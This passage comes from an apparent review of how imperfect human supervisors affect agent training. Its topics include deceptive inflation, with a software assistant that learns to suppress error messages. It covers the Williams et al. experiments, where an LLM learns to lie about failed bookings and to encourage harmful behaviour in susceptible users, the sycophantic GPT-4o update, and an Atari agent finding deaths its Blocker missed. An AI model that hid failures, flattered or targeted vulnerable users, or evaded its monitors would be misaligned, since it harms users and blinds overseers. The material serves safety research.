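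Let J be a policy's true expected reward, as before, and J_obs the reward the supervisor would credit it with on average. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always looks the same to her, standard training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The difference between the two quantities is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Here E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's results, counting zero when she doesn't, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates them.

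A policy that looks best to her but isn't has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better by making her overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, where the policy gives up real reward to make her underestimate it less. Their theorem states that a policy which looks best without being best must show at least one of the two. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

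In their example of deceptive inflation, a software assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, which depends on it. The supervisor reads only the log. The assistant can run the second installation with a command that hides error messages, so if the log contains nothing about CUDA, she can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose a working installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts fail. An open attempt is worth 1 on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But if she thinks there is a probability *p* that a silent log means a hidden failure, the second kind of attempt looks to her as if it is worth

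$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-6p) = 3 - 3p$$

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is below two-thirds, so the assistant will learn to hide its errors unless she is very suspicious of silent logs. Her belief may have been correct at first. For example, *p* = 30% was right if 30% of silent logs came from hidden failures before training. After training, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, so a supervisor who hasn't noticed the change and still believes 30% overrates the assistant. Lang and colleagues point out that she would not overrate it if she were an ideal reasoner who always knew its current policy exactly, but they consider this unrealistic.

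Overjustification arises when the supervisor is too suspicious. For example, a software package might normally print no message when it installs successfully. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, although the supervisor would rather not read pages of output. If she tends to interpret silence as laziness, the assistant learns to produce the long log. Similarly, a kitchen robot might hold up every cup for inspection and take twice as long to empty the tray.

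An algorithm can sometimes recover the true reward if it knows what the supervisor sees and what she believes. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor on four versions of the two examples. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that allowed for her limited view found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was consistent with more than one reward. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so comparing logs cannot show how much she would object to the hiding.

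They also prove that, where the feedback does determine the reward, a small enough mistake about the supervisor's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. But real supervisors don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, and the beliefs they do have are hard to write down. The white lines added for the gripper avoided this problem by giving the evaluators a better view.

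### Singling out susceptible users

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings often has information about the person who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model does with this information. In the critique of the reading and programming study, Carroll and co-authors accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish users' ratings from those of paid raters.

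Other language models simulated all the users, writing their messages and rating the replies on their behalf. The trained model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it towards replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users treated the model as a therapist and wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. They rated the model well if it encouraged them, and it learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

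The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond well to sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background text for that 2% implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It did so even when the text did not describe them as gullible, because other cues still separated the groups.

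Average scores can easily miss a fault like this. If an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none involves a susceptible user. The auditor would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise the harm. The 10% quantile over users would miss it too, because it doesn't reflect how badly the worst-served 2% fare. This model also scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with them).

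Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75%, which improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the reservation and started talking users out of travelling, which the filter detected less reliably. Training had selected for behaviour the filter missed because the filter was now part of the supervision.

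These experiments show that targeting can arise from ordinary training on ratings, but they don't show how common susceptible users are or how real ones would rate such replies. The researchers avoided testing real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Paid raters are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

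### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

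Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which did not test for sycophancy. Results from a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements than to the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

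The user trial could not have been an independent check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct preferences and patterns of use, and the training had already rewarded the model for a thumbs-up. If users liked flattery, both the training and the trial would favour it. The testers' judgement was less precise, but they were comparing the model with a written description of how it should behave.

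This report is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and the report gives no measurements of their separate effects. The report is good evidence that favourable user ratings can accompany behaviour a developer considers unacceptable, but weaker evidence that the new rating signal was the main cause.

### Measuring the supervisor before and after training

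To find out whether an agent has learned to exploit its supervisor's mistakes, an evaluator has to measure reference outcomes and supervisor error before and after training, which requires keeping a copy of the untrained policy. The untrained and trained policies work on the same cases, and supervisors judge the outputs in random order without knowing which policy produced them. The evaluator then compares their verdicts with the reference outcomes. Wen and colleagues' human study is a good model for this, whatever the problems with the training that preceded it.

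The results should include each version's true success rate, its approval rate and the share of its faults that the supervisor missed. If approval rises much more than true success, the agent has improved more at winning approval than at the task. If true success and the share of missed faults both rise, the training has worked, but the supervisor is now a weaker safeguard than the earlier test suggested. Anyone relying on her to catch the remaining faults needs the share missed in the later test.

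Seeded cases chosen before training test whether the supervisor can catch faults that the agent may have stopped making, so by themselves they won't reveal whether the agent has learned what the supervisor misses. The evaluator should add faults collected from the trained policy, and collect new ones after each further round of training. If the model treats users differently, the cases must also come from the kinds of users it encountered in training, with extra cases from small groups.

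The reference outcome must cover what the supervisor cannot see. For the gripper, it could be the object's true position in the simulator, and for the booking assistant, the airline's record of the reservation. The reference outcome also has to stay out of the training reward, or later versions of the agent may learn to exploit its gaps as well. Reference labels can also be wrong, and those errors need a separate correction.

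The measurement after training usually needs more cases, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes. In 500 deliveries, the kitchen robot would make about 200 faults before training, enough to estimate the share its supervisor misses with a margin of error of about six percentage points at 95% confidence. If training cut the fault rate to 12%, the same number of deliveries would contain only 60 faults, and the margin would be about 12 points. Keeping the margin at six points would take nearly 1,900 deliveries.

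## Supervisors who must stop dangerous actions

A robot can recover from a mistaken rating, because later ratings may correct it. But if the robot swings a knife towards someone's arm and the supervisor doesn't stop it, no later feedback will undo the injury. A supervisor in this role serves as a safety device, so an evaluator needs to know how often she fails to stop dangerous actions.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

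In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the supervisor considers unacceptable at any stage of training. Two of the researchers acted as the supervisor, who watched every frame of each slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the supervisor blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent.

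The researchers then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions as well as clearly dangerous ones, and it screened the agent's actions at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction could prevent any of these, so the supervisor didn't need to play well.

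Agents without a guard caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Agents that were never blocked kept causing catastrophes, even though they received a large penalty for each one. Even after mastering Pong, a guarded agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. Attempts became rarer when the researchers switched learning off, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger, because once it avoids a danger, it gets no more feedback that the danger is bad. A guard therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

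Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the easy first level and score more points. Training thus rewarded the agent for finding ways to die that the Blocker didn't recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were mostly rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

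Some of the Blocker's weakness came from its human supervisors' labeling mistakes. The researchers looked through its 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. These supervisors had designed the experiment and were working on a slowed-down game, so ordinary supervisors would probably make more mistakes.

The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

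$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per frame} \times \text{frames per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, the human labelling time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It was short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. In a short conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. At that rate, a person would need 500 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. The paper gives 125 hours, which seems to be the number of four-hour sessions.

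### From miss rates to accidents

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the kitchen robot's actions is dangerous and its supervisor misses 10% of those. One action in 10,000 then causes an accident. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 actions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

As with the chipped glasses, most of the dangerous actions that remain after training may be hard to see, such as moving a knife hidden behind the robot's arm. If the supervisor misses 60% of them, the accident rate is six times higher.

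| Dangerous actions | Share missed | Accidents expected in 10,000 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 60% | 1 | 63% |

In the last row, training has removed five-sixths of the dangerous actions, but the system is no safer than in the first row because the supervisor catches so few of those that remain. An evaluator who multiplied the new danger rate by the old miss rate would expect one accident in 60,000 actions instead of the actual one in 10,000.

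Long periods of use require very low miss rates. For a 95% chance of no accident in a million actions, the accident rate must be no higher than about 1 in 20 million actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the supervisor can miss no more than about 1 in 20,000 dangerous actions.

### What a trial without accidents can show

An evaluator may watch the robot complete *n* actions without an accident. If the true accident rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

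$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 actions without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 accident-free actions, or about 47,000 actions if the plan allows for one accident.

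A clean trial provides even less information about the supervisor, because 10,000 actions include only about ten dangerous ones. If she stops all ten, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. She would have to stop 299 dangerous actions in a row to show that she misses fewer than 1%. At the natural rate, that would take about 300,000 actions.

The rule also assumes that accidents are independent and that nothing changes after the trial. If most accidents happen when the supervisor leaves the room, 10,000 actions in one afternoon provide much less evidence than the same number spread over many days and supervisors. A learning agent can also change its behavior after the trial, as the one in Road Runner did after 16 million frames.

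### How consistently people step in

A supervisor can notice a danger and still step in too late. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people choose when to intervene. They collected 100 videos of π0, a general-purpose robot policy, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would take over.

For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over ten frames (a third of a second). The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

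These figures measure inconsistency, not delay. But if a glass takes two seconds to slip from the gripper and two interventions are more than three seconds apart, at least one is a false alarm or comes too late. The test covered only two people, who watched recordings of failures instead of guarding a live robot. A supervisor who doesn't know whether anything will go wrong may be less consistent.

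Inconsistent timing also makes learning harder. RLIF, the earlier method that learns from interventions, penalises the action just before each takeover. If the operator reacts ten steps after the robot's mistake, the penalty goes to the wrong action. RLIF may also penalise the same action one time and not the next.

GAINS gives the robot +10 for finishing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before an intervention, without identifying which interventions were late. It predicts a range of possible total rewards following an action, whereas most methods predict the average. It discards the highest predictions when setting its training targets because they tend to be too optimistic.

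During training, the robot compares actions by the average of their worst outcomes, usually the lowest 50% or 70%. Suppose a fast push earns 9 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, while a slow push always earns 5.5. The fast push has the higher overall average, at 6, but its worst half averages only 3, so the robot chooses the slow push.

The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. GAINS reached 94% success on the task of pushing boxes into place. The paper reports a lead of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL, apparently in percentage points. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, which favours copying actions that turned out well, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other earlier methods.

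Within 35 to 60 minutes, GAINS reached over 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, using a real robot and human corrections. Each rate covers the latest ten training attempts, averaged over three runs, and counts attempts that needed human help as failures.

The researchers also disturbed the simulated robots, for example by adding noise to their movements, and GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. However, too much caution slowed learning in a cube-picking task when the robot compared only the worst 10% of outcomes.

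These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much inconsistency it can tolerate, because the researchers didn't vary the operators' timing. On the two harder simulated tasks, every method received the same corrections, but these came from a program trained with GAINS and may have suited GAINS best. GAINS can help the robot need fewer interventions, but it can't make a late intervention prevent an accident.

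### Takeovers of mixed quality

Stopping a robot is easier than taking control of it. In *ROVE*, an operator wore a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit or similar tracking equipment to control a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands. When a supervisor saw a failure coming, the robot paused while the operator copied its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back before making progress. This arrangement is safe only if pausing is safe, and it wouldn't be if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil at an angle.

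When trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger, which treats every human correction as an example to follow, the robot did worse on both test tasks than it had with the starting policy, and it often hesitated as the operators had. ROVE instead separates the operator's initial adjustment from the recovery that follows. It learns to predict how well the task can go from each situation and favours actions that improve on that prediction.

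Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE raised success from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster, though the final results come from only 20 and 30 trials respectively. ROVE's predictions lean towards the better outcomes in its data, whereas GAINS chooses actions by their worse outcomes. The two approaches are compatible because they solve different problems. ROVE has to avoid treating a recoverable situation as hopeless just because an operator handled it clumsily, while GAINS is designed to avoid actions that might need an intervention.

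### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

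One reason is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" may start to give that answer too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. They may also start to require stronger evidence before they object, as tired supervisors do. The problem extends beyond laboratory images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards became rare.

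This makes an ordinary test of a supervisor misleading. If half of the movements in the test are dangerous, she might miss 7% of the dangerous ones. If she then misses 30% in a kitchen where dangerous movements are rare, accidents will be more than four times as common as you would expect from the test.

Seeded cases can measure the miss rate under realistic conditions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work. Knowing that the later session was a test may also have made them more careful.

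The evaluator could program a robot to make an occasional unsafe movement and use a separate safety limit to stop it before it does harm. The software must keep these movements out of the training data. Otherwise, an algorithm that counts silence as approval would learn from every unsafe movement the supervisor missed.

Seeding dangerous actions too frequently changes the supervisor behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Placing 300 seeded cases among 3,000 actions would be quick, but one action in ten would then be dangerous. At one seeded case per 1,000 actions, the supervisor would see only about twice the natural number of dangerous actions, but 300 cases would take 300,000 actions. Using fewer cases makes the estimate less precise. If she misses 15 out of 50, her estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%.

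Seeded cases are more useful for measuring how often supervisors miss dangerous actions than for reducing those misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to make people miss fewer rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each case.

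### When more approvals let more danger through

A supervisor can review only the actions that the system refers to her instead of watching everything. Research on this arrangement often assumes that her accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops that assumption. In its simulation, the expert's error rate depends on how many cases the system has already sent her, cases that the system handles itself don't tire her, and she doesn't recover between cases. Each referral therefore makes her less accurate on later cases, in addition to taking up her time.

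Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this idea to software agents that run commands, edit files and deploy code. A guard program gave each of 125 proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the others went to a simulated reviewer. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is her capacity, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

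$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

A supervisor with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions referred at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
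|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets dangerous actions through without review if it refers too few, and exhausts the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive if it refers too many. In this simulation, having her review every action was always worse than having her review about two-thirds of them.

However, no real person reviewed the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. If a reviewer's accuracy didn't fall with her workload, referring another action could never let more danger through. Turan also labelled two-thirds of the actions dangerous, whereas real reviewers would see far fewer dangerous actions and might also miss them because they are rare.

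The curve also leaves out rest breaks. In this model, if each reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, five fresh reviewers handling 25 each would catch every dangerous action. The best share of requests to refer therefore depends on how many reviewers are available and how often they rest.

Turan also asked a language model to label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. Real reviewers may disagree more or less. But if reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous, a miss rate means little unless the evaluator first states whose standard decides what counts as dangerous.

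### How people supervise software agents

Reports from users suggest that frequent approval requests lead some people to stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with software agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in the script to run. Some cases involved both problems. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

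Reviewers who do look can still miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. Each person ran three tasks at once. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

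The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large difference, although the sample was small. A developer who measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that supervision had improved.

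None of these studies measured how accuracy changes over a long series of requests, which Turan had to assume in the simulation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, proposes as a hypothesis for future work that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. It also suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, forbidding some actions, and making mistakes reversible. These measures would reduce the number of requests and the harm from missing a dangerous one.

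Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents also weakens the skills that supervisors need. They warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor supervision. Their proposals include rotating supervisors and teaching them to recognise fatigue. This position paper doesn't test how much these measures would help.

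### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring supervisors to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. Supervisors must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

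Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind barely address whether supervisors can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A provider could show that the stop button works and that supervisors know how to use it without showing how often they press it in time. Seeded cases during normal work would provide that evidence.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that this law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry federation, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

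## Estimating a supervisor's reliability and deciding when to defer

A supervisor will sometimes stop a robot by mistake or give it a wrong instruction, and a robot that always obeys will act on these errors. The robot could do better if it could tell when she is likely to be wrong, but Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result means that it needs further information or assumptions to do this. In practice, algorithms compare her feedback with the task reward, her earlier answers or other people's answers.

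### Checking feedback against the task reward

REPaIR, the algorithm that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues built on their model of imperfect feedback, compares ratings with the total reward for each attempt at the task:

1. The robot attempts the task and records each situation, action and rating, along with the total reward for the attempt.
2. For each action in each situation, it stores the highest total reward from any attempt that included it.
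3. It rescales the stored totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled number is its trust in praise for that action. Its trust in criticism is 1 minus that number.
4. It keeps the rating if trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

For praise, the trust value is

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

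Suppose the kitchen robot's stored totals run from −20 to 80, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85. The babysitter praises three actions. The best attempt with the first action earned 70, so trust is 0.9 and the robot keeps the praise. The best attempt with the second earned 10, so trust is 0.3 and the robot discards the praise. The third action, putting a glass mug on the upper shelf, never appeared in an attempt that earned more than −20, so trust is 0 and the robot turns the praise into criticism.

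This corrects her mistake only if the reward depends on which shelf the mug went to, because REPaIR needs a correct reward function. In Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' simulated task, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Its reward was 100 for ending the task correctly, −10 for ending it too soon or with the wrong contents, and −1 for every other action.

Even with a correct reward, the formula can reverse good feedback. An agent earns 94 if it fills the bins directly, and 92 if it puts a fifth object in the first bin and takes it out again. The supervisor is right to criticise the fifth object, but the attempt still earns a high total. If the lowest stored total is −106, trust in her criticism is only 0.01. This falls below a lower threshold of 0.05, so an agent using that threshold will treat her criticism as praise.

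The researchers tested REPaIR with a simulated supervisor who gave correct feedback in a random subset of states, ranging from 0% to 100% of them. They added it to policy shaping, the method behind Advise, and to two algorithms that combine TAMER with a task reward. TAMER-P sometimes picks the action with the best predicted feedback, and TAMER-W adds the feedback to the action value. All three have a fixed setting for how far to trust the supervisor. They kept this setting at 0.8 when they used REPaIR and tried ten settings without it. The table shows how many of those ten settings did significantly worse than REPaIR, followed by how many did significantly better.

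| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was wrong slightly more often than right. With perfect feedback, it did worse than most settings of TAMER-W and half of those of TAMER-P, because an algorithm that trusts a perfect supervisor benefits from all of her feedback. The paper reports that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83% of feedback levels for each TAMER algorithm and 100% for policy shaping. This count is generous because it includes TAMER-P at 60% correct feedback, where REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four.

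The paper also compares these agents with one that learned from the reward alone. It reports that agents using REPaIR did better than this one only when at least 60% of states received correct feedback, or 80% for TAMER-P. With worse supervisors, REPaIR limited the damage, but agents still did no better than they would have without the feedback. This was true even when the supervisor was always wrong, although an agent could have obtained perfect feedback by reversing all of her ratings.

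A test on a real robot arm was inconclusive. Policy shaping scored 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 and 1,027 for two fixed trust settings, but each was run only five times and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The feedback came from an object detector that failed to detect the cup when the gripper blocked it from view, so the result is only weak evidence of how REPaIR handles human mistakes.

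### Estimating trust in each situation

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) extended this approach to advice. Its algorithm, LUNAA, calculates trust separately for each situation, so a robot can ignore the babysitter's advice about glass mugs and still follow her advice about everything else.

LUNAA computes trust as the lowest of three values: total reward, as in REPaIR, consistency, and behaviour. Consistency is based on up to ten recent pieces of advice in the same situation. If eight of the ten name the upper shelf, consistency is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, and it falls to 0 if only half do. For behaviour, a slow response or a lot of facial movement counts as a sign of doubt. The robot is more likely to reject advice when trust is low or when it has had more time to learn its own policy.

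Scherf and colleagues first tested this in a simulated grid where the advice was wrong in one state. When the wrong advice varied, using consistency and reward together made the agent learn faster than without advice. When the adviser made the same mistake every time, the agent learned more slowly than without advice. Adding simulated signs of doubt solved this problem, but only because the simulated adviser was designed to usually look unsure when she was wrong. When half of the wrong advice looked confident, the agent again learned faster without advice.

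They then asked 28 people to advise a real robot that was sorting blue and orange objects into coloured boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure, so the colours misled people. Participants gave good advice about steps such as grasping an object but often chose the wrong box. The researchers used recordings of this advice to train simulated learners. Learners that tracked trust separately for each situation learned faster than those that relied less on all advice over time.

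Signs of doubt, such as slow responses, may not reveal a misconception. Participants who received no results were wrong more often when choosing a box than when advising on the other steps, but they chose slightly faster, with a median of 1.60 seconds compared with 1.81. In a later experiment, participants who knew that weight mattered took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. A slow response can therefore help detect uncertainty, although a distracted or tired supervisor may also be slow when she is right. The facial measurements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to exclude seven participants with beards from that analysis.

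### Inferring the reliability of several raters

When there is no task reward to check against, an algorithm can compare raters with each other. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, start each rater with a trust of 0.5. The system combines the raters' answers, then raises its trust in those who agreed with the combined answer and lowers it for those who disagreed. If α is the accumulated evidence for a rater and β the evidence against, her trust is

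$$P = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 2}$$

Early on, the system mainly uses a weighted vote. As evidence accumulates, it relies more on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the raters' probabilities as if their errors were independent. The system's confidence is the probability of the more likely answer minus that of the less likely one. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, confidence is 0.2, and the system has an 80% chance of asking about the same action again if it comes up later.

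With 50 simulated raters and 1,000 questions, this combination was almost always more accurate than simple voting, weighted voting or Bayes' rule alone. Voting did slightly better when all the raters were equally reliable and less than 75% accurate. In a simulated grid with five raters who averaged 70% accuracy, the agent did about 90% as well as the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one rater.

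*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) adds a second source of evidence. Its algorithm extends Advise to several trainers and uses the policy learned from the task reward as its starting estimate of which actions are best. It then alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each trainer's accuracy until both settle.

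Their simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Under Advise's rule, if all four approve an action, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of about 23. If the first three approve and the fourth disapproves, the odds rise by a factor of 126, because the fourth trainer is usually wrong and its disapproval is therefore evidence that the action is good.

When the trainers' accuracy varied between 20% and 80%, an agent that estimated their accuracy did well throughout. An agent that always assumed 80% got the best result overall when that was correct, but did badly when it was wrong. Evaluators who have measured a supervisor's accuracy should therefore give the agent that figure instead of making it estimate accuracy from scratch.

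The same paper uses the agent's uncertainty to choose which actions to ask about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent controlled a virtual adult's insulin. During training, blood glucose stayed in the target range 88.6% of the time when the agent asked about the actions it was most uncertain about, 80.4% when it asked about random actions, and 60.6% when it received no feedback. All the trainers were programs, and each one's accuracy was the same in every situation, so the algorithm could not learn that a trainer is wrong only in some situations.

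### Raters who share a mistake

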